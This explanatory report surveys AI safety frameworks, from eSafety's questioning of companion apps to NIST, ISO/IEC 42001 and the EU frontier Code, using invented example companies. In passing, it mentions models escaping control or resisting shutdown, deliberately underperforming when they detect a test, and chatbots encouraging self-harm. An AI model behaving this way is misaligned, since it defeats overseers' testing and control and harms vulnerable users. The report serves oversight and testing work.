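# AI safety frameworks for generative systems: what they contain and why adoption is patchy

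## What is an AI safety framework, and who is asked to use one?

An AI safety framework is a set of principles, processes and controls for keeping an AI system safe, from development through to public use. Governments, standards bodies and AI companies have written them, mostly as advice. More recently, regulators have begun asking companies that offer generative AI (systems that produce new text, images, audio or video) which frameworks they use and how they test their models.

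On 16 October 2025, Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner (eSafety), asked the companies behind Chai, Character.AI, Chub AI and Nomi about their use of safety frameworks. All four were companion apps, which are chatbot services marketed for friendship, emotional support or romance. According to eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, each company received a list of safety frameworks and testing techniques. It had to state which of these, or which others, it had used between July and September 2025 to stop its service from generating child sexual abuse material, pornography or content about self-harm. None reported using a framework on the list, though all four reported some testing.

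A company's answer to whether it uses an AI safety framework is hard to interpret without knowing what counts as "using" one and whose model the answer is about.

### Frameworks, tests and what counts as use

eSafety's notices define an AI safety framework as "a structured set of principles, processes, and controls" that should keep AI systems safe, trustworthy and compliant throughout their life and help a company govern the risks. In practice, a framework specifies, for example, who may approve a release, what evidence that person needs to see, and what happens after something goes wrong.

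A testing technique is narrower than a framework. It is a procedure for finding out how a system behaves. The best known is red-teaming, in which dedicated people "search for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse", as eSafety puts it. They often look for inputs that make a model misbehave. Another is the automated evaluation, a repeatable test that scores a model on a fixed set of tasks or prompts.

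Frameworks usually call for tests, but a company can test without having a framework. For example, an engineer who tries to coax self-harm instructions out of a chatbot is red-teaming. If nobody has to read her notes and no rule specifies which results would hold back a release, the company has tested the chatbot without a framework. eSafety listed frameworks and techniques together, which makes the two easy to confuse, but it also wrote that both need "clear follow-through".

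The provider, meaning whoever offers users a generative model or a service built on one, is accountable. The term covers both a seven-person company with a companion app and a developer with a billion users.

A provider adopts a framework when it commits to it, publicly or internally. It applies the framework when it carries out the framework's measures on every model in service that the framework covers. A company that runs nine models, promises to red-team all of them, and tests only the two newest has adopted a rule but not applied it. A company may also carry out much of a framework without ever having committed to it by name.

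Even when a company applies a framework in full, its safeguards may not work. Telecompaper's *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms* reports on a statement by Julie Inman Grant, the eSafety Commissioner, marking ten years in the job. She argued that company policies and assurances cannot establish whether safeguards are effective, and that regulators need the technical skill and the powers to examine the systems themselves. Her point also applies to the 2025 notices, because eSafety ran no technical tests to check what the four companies told it.

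### Who controls the model

Many apps run on models that someone else trained. In a simplified example, a developer trains a language model on an enormous collection of text and releases it for download. A hobbyist fine-tunes it, training it further on a smaller set of romantic role-play examples, and posts the result on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. A start-up picks that version for its companion app, writes a system prompt (the standing instructions that set a character's tone and limits) and sells subscriptions.

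The developer chose the original training data, and nobody who receives the model later can remove anything from it. The hobbyist chose the fine-tuning data and may have weakened refusals that the developer had trained in. The start-up chose neither dataset and may not know what either contained, but it runs the service where the conversations take place. It can screen what users type before the model receives it, check the model's output before users see it, fine-tune the model again, or replace it.

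eSafety sorts models by where they come from:

- A proprietary model is one that a company develops and trains for exclusive use in its own products.
- A commercial baseline model is the original version that its creator sells, before anyone modifies it.
- A commercial fine-tuned model has already had further training when its seller releases it.
- A community fine-tuned model comes from members of an open platform such as Hugging Face, who adapt a model and share it publicly.

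With a proprietary model, eSafety considers the provider responsible for everything: the training data, the fine-tuning, the filtering of prompts and the output. With the other types, the provider may know little about the training, but it can still filter inputs and outputs and is responsible for doing so. A developer's control also depends on how the model reaches the app. A developer that runs a commercial model on its own servers can add filters or cut off a customer, while the developer of a downloaded model can do neither.

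The four companion apps differed a good deal in what they were built on. These are the shares of each app's models in service, as the companies reported them:

| App | Proprietary | Commercial baseline | Commercial fine-tuned | Community fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chai | 44% | 22% | 33% | none |
| Character.AI | 33% | none | 52% | 15% |
| Chub AI | none | none | none | 100% |
| Nomi | 17% | 67% | none | 17% |

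The percentages are shares of models, so they do not show how many conversations each type handled. A single model could handle most of an app's conversations. Chub AI relied entirely on community models and had further fine-tuned 56% of them itself.

The label "proprietary" also suggests more control than a company may have. Nomi told eSafety that it did no initial training on its proprietary models, so someone else presumably chose the initial training data. Chai relied on an outside partner to host one of its proprietary models and run the safety mechanisms on it. To find out what a company could have done differently, a regulator has to ask about each stage separately.

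Australian policy allows for this. The Basic Online Safety Expectations are the government's statement of what online services should do to keep Australians safe, and since 2024 they have included a section on generative AI. Under that section, services should build safety into the design and upkeep of their AI features and act in advance to reduce the chance that people will use them to produce unlawful or harmful material. Suitable steps include blocking dangerous prompts and, as far as is reasonably practicable, keeping such material out of training data. eSafety's *Basic Online Safety Expectations Regulatory Guidance* (2025) adds red-teaming. eSafety accepts that the right steps depend on where a service sits in the chain of development and deployment, and on what it controls. The start-up in the example can therefore reasonably explain why it never inspected the original training data,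 but not why its own app lacks a filter.

The Expectations apply to social media, messaging and gaming services, and a broad class of websites and apps that includes some services that deploy or distribute generative models. They could therefore cover a site that hosts models for download as well as the app people use. eSafety chooses which providers to question by notice. It must consider the complaints it has received, any weaknesses in a provider's safety practices and any past breaches, and it may consider other matters, such as a service's reach and whether children use it. eSafety said that choosing the four companion apps did not in itself mean it was more concerned about them than about other services.

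### Three families of framework

The frameworks in circulation fall roughly into three families, which differ mainly in the harm their authors had in mind.

General risk management frameworks cover all the kinds of harm an organisation's AI could cause, from discriminatory decisions and leaks of private data to malfunctions. The best known are the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI inside an organisation. Because both are broad enough to apply to a bank's lending model as well as a chatbot, each company has to work out what the general instructions mean for its own product.

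Safety by Design, which eSafety promotes, addresses harm to people who use online services, such as sexual exploitation, abuse, and children's exposure to pornography or self-harm material. It is not specific to AI. Its central idea is that companies should build in protection at every stage of a product's life instead of adding it after people get hurt. One of its principles is that "the burden of safety should never fall solely upon the user". eSafety describes the principles as achievable for providers "of all sizes and stages of maturity" and offers separate self-assessment tools for early-stage and larger companies.

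Frontier safety frameworks address severe, large-scale harm from the most capable models of their time, such as help with building weapons of mass destruction, major cyberattacks, or a model that escapes its developer's control. Each developer writes its own plan for identifying and limiting these risks. Twelve companies published such frameworks in 2025, according to *Second key update* (2025), a page by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources on an interim report by independent experts. The experts found that implementation could be mixed, so leading developers, too, may adopt a framework without applying it consistently.

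A "no" therefore means different things for different frameworks. A companion app that runs on a small community model has little use for a plan about biological weapons, so it would be odd to mark the app down for lacking one. It is much more worrying if the app has no equivalent of Safety by Design, because its users are likely to meet the harms that family of frameworks covers. The largest developers have no such excuse for picking one family, because they train frontier models, offer them to the public as chatbots, and manage the ordinary risks of a big organisation.

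### What legal force a framework carries

NIST's framework is voluntary, so a company may follow all of it, some of it or none without penalty.

A certifiable standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001, is also optional, but an outside auditor can check whether a company meets it and issue a certificate. The certificate means the auditor found that the company has a working system for managing its AI, not that a particular model behaves well.

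Some codes, such as the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, help a company show that it complies with a law. Signing the code is optional, but the duties in the EU's AI Act bind the companies they cover whether or not they sign. A signatory can point to the code as its way of meeting those duties, while a company that doesn't sign has to show compliance in another way.

A binding duty is a legal requirement in its own right, with penalties for breach.

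A document's name doesn't reliably show whether a company has to follow it. In Australia, industry associations draft "codes" for online safety and eSafety determines "standards", and both are mandatory for the services they cover. An ISO standard, however, is mandatory only if a law or contract makes it so.

Complying with Australia's Expectations is not mandatory, and the direct consequence of falling short is that eSafety may publish a statement saying so. Companies must, however, answer a notice about them. eSafety's *Responses to transparency notices* explains that notices are enforceable and backed by civil penalties. The maximum for a company is 2,500 penalty units, or A$782,500 at the A$313 per unit that eSafety gives. The maximum for breaching the mandatory codes and standards is A$49.5 million per breach. A company that met those codes and standards could therefore lawfully use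 none of the listed frameworks, as long as it replied to the notice and said so.

Voluntary documents can still gain some legal weight indirectly. Under the Expectations, providers should take "reasonable steps", and they have to justify what they do. eSafety treats reasonableness as an objective test that current standards and practices can influence. If most comparable services come to red-team every model, a company that does not will find it harder to defend its position, even though no rule requires red-teaming. Complying with a mandatory code may not be enough either, because eSafety regards the code as a minimum.

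Australia is now moving towards binding duties. On 25 November 2026 Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act, which sets minimum safety standards for online services, including AI chatbots. The maximum penalty is 5% of a company's global revenue, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026). The Act supersedes the industry codes, according to Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026). Smalley (2026), in *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*, reported that platforms will also have to assess their risks in writing every year. Voluntary frameworks have long included regular risk assessment, which the Act makes a legal obligation.

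## What do the general frameworks ask a provider to do?

Almost any provider of generative AI can use these five frameworks: the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001, eSafety's Safety by Design measures, and one governance framework each from Singapore and China. They overlap heavily. Under all of them, a provider works out what could go wrong, acts on it and keeps records, but makes most of the hard decisions itself.

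Harbour is an invented companion app with nine employees and six models. Users choose a character, and each character runs on one of the models:

- Model 1 is a commercial baseline model on its developer's servers. It handles about 70% of conversations.
- Models 2 and 3 are commercial fine-tuned models, also on their developers' servers.
- Models 4, 5 and 6 are community fine-tuned models for romantic role-play. Harbour downloaded them and runs them itself.

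Fine-tuning for role-play can make a model agreeable, so it may reply with encouragement when a user in crisis tells a character that they want to hurt themselves. Most of the four companion apps that eSafety questioned in 2025 did not refer users who talked about suicide or self-harm to support services, according to the eSafety Commissioner's *eSafety report shows AI companions are putting children at risk*.

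### NIST's four functions

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) divides AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. An unofficial summary, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile*, counts 19 categories and 72 subcategories under them. Most subcategories describe an outcome, such as having an inventory of AI systems, and the company chooses how to achieve it.

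Govern covers the company's own arrangements, including policies, responsibilities and rules for dealing with suppliers, and it applies across the other three functions. Harbour's founder would list all six models, with the source and version of each, and name the person who can take a model offline at any hour. The list matters because nobody at Harbour has looked at Model 6, which handles only 2% of conversations, since launch.

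Mapping a risk means establishing its context: what the system is for, who uses it, what it depends on and whom it could hurt. Harbour would record that many of its users are lonely, that some are under 18 whatever age they gave at sign-up, and that its system prompts forbid characters to break role. That last rule matters a lot because a character that must stay in role can't easily direct a user to a helpline.

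Under measure, the company chooses tests, runs them, and records which risks it can't measure. Harbour's staff write 200 short conversations in which a user states or hints at an intention to self-harm, and run them through every model. Someone who didn't build the characters reads the replies, because the framework calls for assessors other than the front-line developers. Models 1 to 3 give no replies that encourage self-harm, Models 4 and 6 give two each, and Model 5 gives 14, or 7%. Harbour also notes that short scripts can't reproduce the months real users spend talking to a character.

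Under Manage, the company decides what to do about the results. Harbour takes Model 5 offline and rewrites its system prompts. It also adds a classifier, a program that labels messages, to spot signs of crisis and replace the character's reply with a plain message and helpline details. It then reruns the 200 conversations. It keeps both sets of results as evidence, along with the decision about Model 5 and the name of the person who made it.

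The four functions did not require Harbour to withdraw Model 5. Under the framework, each organisation decides how much risk it will tolerate. If Harbour had set its limit at 10%, Model 5 would have passed, and Harbour could still have carried out all four functions.

The framework leaves the limit open because NIST wrote it for organisations of all sizes and in all sectors, and no single error rate makes sense for a bank, a hospital and a chat app. A written limit is also useful to outsiders, even when it is a bad one. A regulator who finds "10%" in Harbour's records can challenge it, which is much harder if the founder never wrote the limit down.

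### What the generative AI profile adds

In July 2024 NIST published a companion document, the Generative AI Profile, which narrows the general framework to risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. It names 12:

- information that helps people build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- confabulation, meaning false content that a model presents with confidence
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
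- data privacy
- environmental impacts
- harmful bias
- human-AI configuration, meaning problems in how people relate to a system, such as relying on it too much
- information integrity
- information security
- intellectual property
- obscene or degrading content
- value chain and component integration, meaning problems that arrive with other companies' models, data or software

At least five entries on this list apply to the conversation Harbour is worried about. The most obvious is dangerous content, which includes recommendations to self-harm. The user may also have become emotionally entangled with the character, which is a problem of human-AI configuration. Model 5 came from a stranger, which is a value chain problem. The record of the conversation is sensitive personal data. And a model offering help might confabulate a helpline number, so Harbour should store the real number in its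 software.

The profile also suggests more than 200 actions. Each links to a subcategory of the main framework and to one or more of the 12 risks, so a small company can choose the ones that fit its situation. They focus on governance, testing before release, disclosing incidents, and content provenance, which means showing where content came from. Harbour can skip most of the actions on weapons, at least until it offers a model with far more scientific ability than a role-play app needs.

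Both documents may change soon. NIST says it is revising the main framework, though it had not published version 2.0 as of May 2026, according to the unofficial summary. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. These cuts would not affect how Harbour handles self-harm.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and what a certificate covers

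ISO/IEC 42001 covers similar topics. Like the quality standard ISO 9001, it is a management-system standard, so its requirements apply to how an organisation runs itself: who sets policy, how staff assess risks, what records they keep, and how they correct mistakes.

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) reproduces the 2023 international text unchanged. That text is still in use. Slovenia's standards body kept it when publishing the European adoption in May 2026 as *Information technology* (SIST, 2026).

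Harbour would begin by choosing which parts of its business the management system covers. Its top managers then approve an AI policy and set criteria for which risks are acceptable. Staff assess the risks against those criteria and choose controls, which are measures to change or contain a risk. An annex lists 38 controls. Harbour doesn't have to use them all, but it must compare its own choices with the list and explain in a statement of applicability why it included or excluded each control. Management must approve any remaining risk.

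The company must also assess the system's effects on individuals and society, including the effects of foreseeable misuse. Harbour would record in this assessment that its users include people at risk of suicide, and that under the standard's guidance it should consider the protection children need. A companion document, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), includes a taxonomy of harms and benefits and an example template, so a small company doesn't need to design its own.

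For the self-harm risk, Harbour would include the control on testing, under which the company defines its tests and the criteria for using them. It would also include event logs, which must run at least while a system is in use, and a channel for people to report harm. The control on suppliers is harder to apply. Harbour needs a process to ensure that what suppliers provide fits its own approach to safety, but it can't send a questionnaire to the anonymous hobbyist who posted Model 5 on Hugging Face. It could exclude the control on preparing data because it trains no models, and an auditor would check whether that reasoning is sound.

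The standard is also fairly specific about what a provider must do after a failure. Suppose a user complains that a character on Model 4 encouraged them to hurt themselves. If the reply breached Harbour's own requirements, Harbour has to correct the problem, perhaps by patching the prompt, but it also has to deal with the consequences, find the cause, and check whether the same thing could happen elsewhere. It might discover that the creator of Model 4 used the same role-play data for Model 6. Harbour must then review whether the fix worked, and record each step.

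If Harbour wants a certificate, an outside certification body audits its management system. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification* (2025) sets the rules for these bodies. Each auditor needs at least four years of work in information technology or data protection, at least one year related to AI systems, and 24 hours of training on this kind of audit. Certifiers may not sell AI consulting to their clients or carry out the clients' internal audits, which the standard makes compulsory. Harbour would have to find an impartial internal auditor among its nine employees or pay a second outside firm.

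The auditor examines whether Harbour's management system meets the standard and whether Harbour follows that system. The auditor reads the policy, the risk assessment and the statement of applicability, and looks for evidence that staff do what these documents require. A competent auditor wouldn't pass Harbour if its staff ignored its policies. The audit can't go ahead if Harbour withholds records the auditor needs. The audit team must also be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the part of the management system that failed.

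The certificate still provides little information about how Model 5 behaves. Harbour wrote the risk criteria and chose the tests, the acceptable error rate and the rules for release. It could therefore set its error limit at 10%, measure 7%, file the result properly and pass the audit. If a model misses its targets, the standard advises the company to reconsider the intended use or manage the deficiencies, but does not ban release. A larger company could also narrow the certificate's scope by certifying one division and leaving its chatbot out.

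ISO/IEC's rules require the certificate to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services, so Harbour couldn't advertise a "certified safe companion". The certificate must also identify the version of the statement of applicability that the auditor used. To understand what Harbour's certificate means, a customer or regulator should ask for that statement and the scope, and then separately for the test results. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* similarly distinguishes the standard, which deals mainly with organisational practices, from laws such as the EU's AI Act, which target individual AI systems.

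### Safety by Design at each stage of a system's life

Safety by Design gets to specific product features much sooner than the NIST and ISO documents. The eSafety Commissioner's *Generative AI* page, updated in August 2026, lists three principles and still refers companies to an August 2023 position statement for the details.

Under the principle of service provider responsibility, Harbour can't rely on a warning in its terms of use that characters may give bad advice. User empowerment and autonomy means giving people control over what happens to them on the service, so Harbour might add a button that ends the role-play at once and shows sources of help. Under transparency and accountability, Harbour would explain publicly what its protections are and how well they work, including for the models that few people use.

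The 2023 statement applies these principles by assigning measures to ten stages in the life of a generative system, so a provider knows when to act. Harbour can't control its suppliers' stages, but it chooses its models. Under Safety by Design, it would write down the self-harm risk before choosing Model 5 and ask whether an app for lonely people needs a model whose creator may have removed refusals. NIST's framework would also let Harbour raise this question early, but a company in a hurry can more easily treat NIST's measure function as a single test just before launch.

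Since then, eSafety has added more practical detail through its guidance on the Basic Online Safety Expectations. Besides filtering and red-teaming, eSafety suggests that providers:

- consult people with specialist knowledge of the harms
- show users a prompt or nudge when they try to misuse a system
- let users report bad output and follow what happens to the report
- mark AI-generated material so that others can identify it
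- publish model cards or system cards, which describe what a system can do, its limits and its intended uses

For Harbour, consulting specialists may be the most valuable item. A suicide-prevention worker would probably improve the 200 test conversations more than another engineer would, because people in crisis often speak indirectly. Watermarking does not reduce this risk, because the user already knows that the character is artificial and may be attached to it anyway.

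eSafety also asks providers to consider how ordinary business decisions affect safety, such as cutting trust and safety staff or creating subscription tiers with different safety features. If Harbour planned a premium tier with weaker filters, it would need to assess the effect on users at risk before selling it, and keep the assessment. eSafety also warns that user reports and other reactive measures may not be enough by themselves.

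Other additions deal with particular harms. eSafety has published a "Converge" edition on generative AI and child sexual exploitation, part of a series on technologies that intersect with a specific harm. Since 22 December 2024, an enforceable standard on child sexual abuse and pro-terror material has applied to some services that deploy or distribute generative models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued eSafety Commissioner regulatory guidance for compliance with Online Safety Industry Standard*. eSafety then registered industry codes that cover AI companion chatbots (eSafety Commissioner, *New industry codes seek to take on AI chatbots that encourage suicide*). The codes on age-restricted material took effect on 9 March 2026. The eSafety Commissioner's *From homework to heartache* lists self-harm and suicidal ideation among the material they should protect children from.

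The codes matter to Harbour mainly because some of its users are under 18. The broader Expectations cover adults in crisis, and treat the promotion of suicide and self-harm as harmful whatever the user's age. Under the Expectations, eSafety can ask for evidence that a measure works. It can publish a statement of compliance only if the provider met every relevant expectation throughout a given period, and it looks for proof that the steps operated "effectively and consistently". Harbour would therefore need to keep figures on how often its classifier catches or misses a crisis, because test results from launch day would not be enough.

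### Singapore's and China's additions

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the AI Verify Foundation published the Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI in May 2024. It has nine parts: accountability, data, trusted development and deployment, incident reporting, testing and assurance, security, content provenance, research on safety and alignment, and AI for the public good. Some of these are tasks for governments and researchers, so the document is less of a company checklist than NIST's profile.

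Its most distinctive part covers who should be responsible for a failure that involves several companies. The framework proposes dividing responsibility according to how much control each company has, modelled on cloud computing, where the host and the customer agree in advance who secures what. It also discusses indemnities and insurance, so that people who are harmed don't depend entirely on proving who was at fault. The other four frameworks offer much less on compensation.

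Harbour would use this to settle terms with the developers of Models 1 to 3. The contracts could specify who screens for signs of crisis, how fast each side reports a serious failure, and who pays if a filter stops working. For Models 4 to 6, Harbour has nobody to sign a contract with, so it bears all the responsibility. Seeing this written down might deter Harbour from using community models.

The Singaporean framework also promotes disclosure in the style of a food label, with standard information about data, test results, known risks and safeguards. It encourages testing by independent third parties as well. Harbour could publish a one-page label for each character and have an outside tester repeat its 200 conversations. Users would then have a result for the particular model they are talking to, which an ISO certificate doesn't provide.

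TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, published version 1.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and version 2.0 in September 2025. Version 2.0 divides risks into those inherent in the technology, those that arise from its use, and wider effects on society. It pairs risks with technical and governance measures, and gives separate guidance to people who develop, run and use AI systems.

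The range of risks is unusually wide for a general framework. It includes everyday problems such as faulty output, but also people losing control of an AI system, which Western documents mostly leave to frontier safety frameworks. Version 2.0 also lists addiction to human-like chatbots and dependence on them. These risks are similar to the "emotional entanglement" in NIST's profile, and they are especially relevant to Harbour's business model.

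Version 2.0 adds principles for grading risks according to where a system operates, how capable it is and how many people it reaches. Harbour would record a grade for its app and the reasons for it. Its small size suggests a low grade, though its vulnerable users call for a higher one, and the framework has no formula for weighing the two. Harbour would then match its measures to the grade, including a way for a human to step in, and record each time someone does. A company that looked only at the average conversation would probably grade itself too low, since very few conversations involve a crisis.

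### How the five compare

Harbour could meet much of all five frameworks with one set of records: the list of models, the risk assessment, the test results for each model, the decision to withdraw Model 5, and the log of incidents since. The frameworks differ more in who sees these records and what that person can do about them. None of the five sets a maximum error rate for Model 5, although a separate Chinese standard for generative AI services includes numerical pass marks.

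| Framework | Risks covered | Who it is for | Does it set pass marks? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework and generative AI profile | AI risks in general, plus 12 for generative AI | Any organisation that develops or uses AI | No, the organisation sets its own tolerance | Nobody outside, unless the company invites them |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Whatever the organisation identifies, including effects on people and society | Any organisation that provides or uses AI | Requirements for management, but none for a model's error rate | Internal auditors, and a certification body if the company wants a certificate |
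| eSafety's Safety by Design measures | Harm to people online | Online services of all sizes | No | The provider itself, though eSafety can demand answers under the Expectations |
| Singapore's framework | Nine areas, including liability and incident reporting | Developers, app providers, governments and researchers | No | Nobody by default, but it encourages independent testing |
| China's framework, version 2.0 | Technical faults, harmful uses, social effects and loss of control | Developers, service operators and users | No, it offers principles for grading risk | Nobody under the framework itself, though regulators enforce separate rules |

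## What must a framework for the most advanced models contain?

Unlike Harbour, the developer of a frontier model can't skip most of the actions on weapons in NIST's profile. It needs to decide in advance what level of danger would lead it to add protections or hold back a release, and frontier safety frameworks exist to record that decision. The European Union has gone furthest in specifying what these frameworks must contain, in a code that builds on earlier voluntary promises.

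### How companies came to write these frameworks

The UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) days before it hosted an AI safety summit that November. The document lists nine processes that frontier developers already used or that researchers had proposed. Several, such as evaluating models and sharing information about them, resemble parts of the general frameworks. Responsible capability scaling is more specific to frontier models. A developer decides in advance how much risk it will accept and which protections it will add at each threshold. It also prepares to pause development or release if a model reaches a threshold before the protections are ready.

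The UK government wanted thresholds specific enough that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. It conceded that the science of evaluation was probably too immature to define such thresholds for every risk. It also stressed that it was not requiring any of the nine processes.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed voluntary commitments, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. Each agreed to publish a safety framework with thresholds, chosen by the company, beyond which it would consider a risk "intolerable". The law firm Freshfields noted that they also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

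Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to 20. Twelve of the 20 had published a framework by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, listed six signatories that had published none. Of the other two, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI on its devices.

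All twelve frameworks included protections for deployed models and some form of accountability, but only nine had capability thresholds and only eight had conditions for halting development.

### Which models the EU's chapter covers

According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Code's Safety and Security chapter, published on 10 July 2025, applies only to general-purpose models with systemic risk. The AI Act presumes that a model has the capabilities to qualify if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic).

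That threshold may cover more companies than the drafters intended. In a statement accompanying the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) puts the number at about 33 models when the Code came out. The Commission can change the threshold, and a developer can contest the presumption for a particular model.

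The chapter has ten commitments. A developer that signs must write a framework, follow it and update it. The developer must finish the framework at least two weeks before releasing the model in the EU and give an unredacted copy within five business days to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

### Identifying and analysing the risks

Suppose that Alder, an invented developer, has signed the Code and is preparing to release a new general-purpose model. Alder must assess four risks, however unlikely it considers them:

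- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

Alder must also look for other systemic risks to health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include risks to public mental health and risks from child sexual abuse material, which overlap with the harms eSafety asked the companion apps about. But a risk is systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, so Alder could leave out the risk of encouraging self-harm by arguing that small role-play models do this too.

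For each risk, Alder writes scenarios, such as one in which a moderately skilled criminal group uses the model to break into a hospital's network. The scenario helps Alder decide what to test, because a group like this needs the model to do much more than explain what a computer virus is.

Alder then looks at past incidents and at what competing models can do, tests its own model, and works out the steps by which harm could occur. It uses this evidence to estimate the probability and severity of harm. The estimate can be a range of percentages and a cost in euros, or a single word such as "moderate".

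The rules for the tests are stricter. Testers must try to draw out the model's full abilities, with at least as much skill as the attackers in the scenario would have. They must also minimise the risk that a model deliberately underperforms because it has detected a test. Under the Code, at least 20 business days of testing is appropriate for most risks and methods, which makes it harder for a company to leave testing to the last few days before a launch.

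Independent outside evaluators must also test the model unless Alder searches early and still can't find anyone qualified, or the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To count as similarly safe or safer, the new model must introduce no materially different way for the harm to occur and score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. Alder must also know of no other reason to think the new model is materially riskier.

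Alder can use a reference model that hasn't gone through the chapter's own process if the model was on the market before the Code came out, Alder knows enough about it, and Alder has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. This spares developers from repeating expensive tests on every small model, but some comparisons therefore start from a model that nobody assessed under these rules.

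### How a risk tier works

A risk tier is a level of risk that a developer defines in advance and links to particular protections. Under the Code, Alder must define tiers by what a model can do, although it may add other measures, such as the model's tendencies or an estimate of the harm. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached.

The Code doesn't contain ready-made tiers. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) offers some as illustrations and warns that the protections attached to them may not be sufficient. A model reaches METR's first tier for cyberattacks when it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. METR reasons that such a model could automate attacks that currently need teams of skilled people, and so make them more frequent.

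Alder adopts this tier. Its testers collect 80 challenges with known completion times for human experts, give the model the tools a capable attacker would use, and run each challenge several times. The model nearly always solves challenges that take experts an hour and rarely solves those that take them a week. Its success rate falls to 50% on challenges that take experts about seven hours, so it appears to be just below the tier.

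However, the Code requires a safety margin because testers may have missed some of the model's ability, the model may improve after the test, and attackers may find ways round the protections. Alder's framework sets the margin at a quarter, so Alder treats the tier as reached at six hours instead of eight, and the model exceeds that lower threshold.

In METR's example, Alder would now need several protections before release. It would check the identity of users who want advanced hacking abilities and could send other users' hacking requests to a weaker model. Software and staff would watch for criminal use. Alder would also train the model to refuse harmful requests and filter its inputs and outputs.

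None of this helps if someone steals the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief can run a copy without Alder's filters. METR's example therefore requires that, before development begins, security be good enough to stop most malicious attackers, a level the research organisation RAND calls SL3. If Alder discovers only at the final test that its security is too weak, it has already broken this rule.

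Alder asks red-teamers to attack the protected model through accounts without identity checks. They obtain working attack code in 9 of 300 attempts. Alder judges the risk unacceptable, so under the Code it can't release the model as planned. It limits hacking features to security firms it has vetted, improves the filters and assesses the risk again. This time the red-teamers succeed once in 300 attempts.

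Neither the Code nor METR's example determines whether one success is acceptable. For this tier, METR asks only for "best-effort" refusals and filters. Alder's managers have to decide, as Harbour's founder had to decide whether 7% was too high. Unlike Harbour, Alder must also justify its answer to the AI Office. If Alder accepts the remaining risk, it can release the model.

In METR's biological tier, by contrast, the test for the protections is clearer than the test for the danger. A model reaches the tier if it makes non-experts significantly more likely to succeed with a chemical or biological weapon that could kill more than 100 people. A developer can't measure this directly by asking volunteers to build a weapon, so METR points to three models from 2025 whose developers had already taken precautions because the models might be that dangerous. A model with similar scores on relevant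 benchmarks counts as reaching the tier unless better evidence suggests otherwise. For the protections, METR asks the developer to verify that thousands of hours of red-teaming can't find a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards across many requests.

METR compared the companies' own biological thresholds in force in December 2025 and found that these also vary. Anthropic set one at significant help for people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. OpenAI's threshold also concerned novices, but measured the model's help against the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compared the expected harm with a baseline without generative AI. Microsoft distinguished help for experts from help for people with less training, and sorted the results into four levels. Two companies could run the same tests on the same model and disagree about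 whether it had crossed a threshold, because there is no agreed measure of "significant" or "meaningful" help.

### Forecasting the next tier

Measure 1.1 of the Code also requires a developer to estimate, for each systemic risk that has tiers, when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. The developer can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. The estimate may draw on surveys or on forecasts made jointly with other companies.

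For Alder, the next cyber tier in METR's example is 40 hours. With the same safety margin of a quarter, Alder would treat a model as having reached that tier at 30 hours. Alder's records show that its best model could handle challenges of 1.75 hours a year ago, 3.5 hours six months ago and 7 hours now, each at a 50% success rate. If the length keeps doubling every six months, Alder's best model will reach 28 hours in a year and 30 hours about a month later.

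Three data points are a weak basis for a trend, so Alder should give a range. The model would reach 30 hours in a little over eight months if the length doubles every four months, or in about 17 months if it doubles every eight. Alder should also explain what could make both estimates wrong, such as a new training method.

The forecast is useful because some protections take a long time to build. For the 40-hour tier, METR's example requires security that can keep out sophisticated state-level attackers, again before development begins. If Alder needs 18 months to build it, even the slowest forecast leaves too little time, and Alder must speed up its security work or delay training. Without a forecast, it might notice the conflict only when the model was nearly finished and commercial pressure to release it was strongest.

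The Code doesn't specify a forecasting method or how accurate a forecast must be. The AI Office can compare Alder's forecasts with the models Alder later builds, but a company that repeatedly predicts dates that are too late can at first blame uncertainty. A shared method would make poor forecasts easier to spot.

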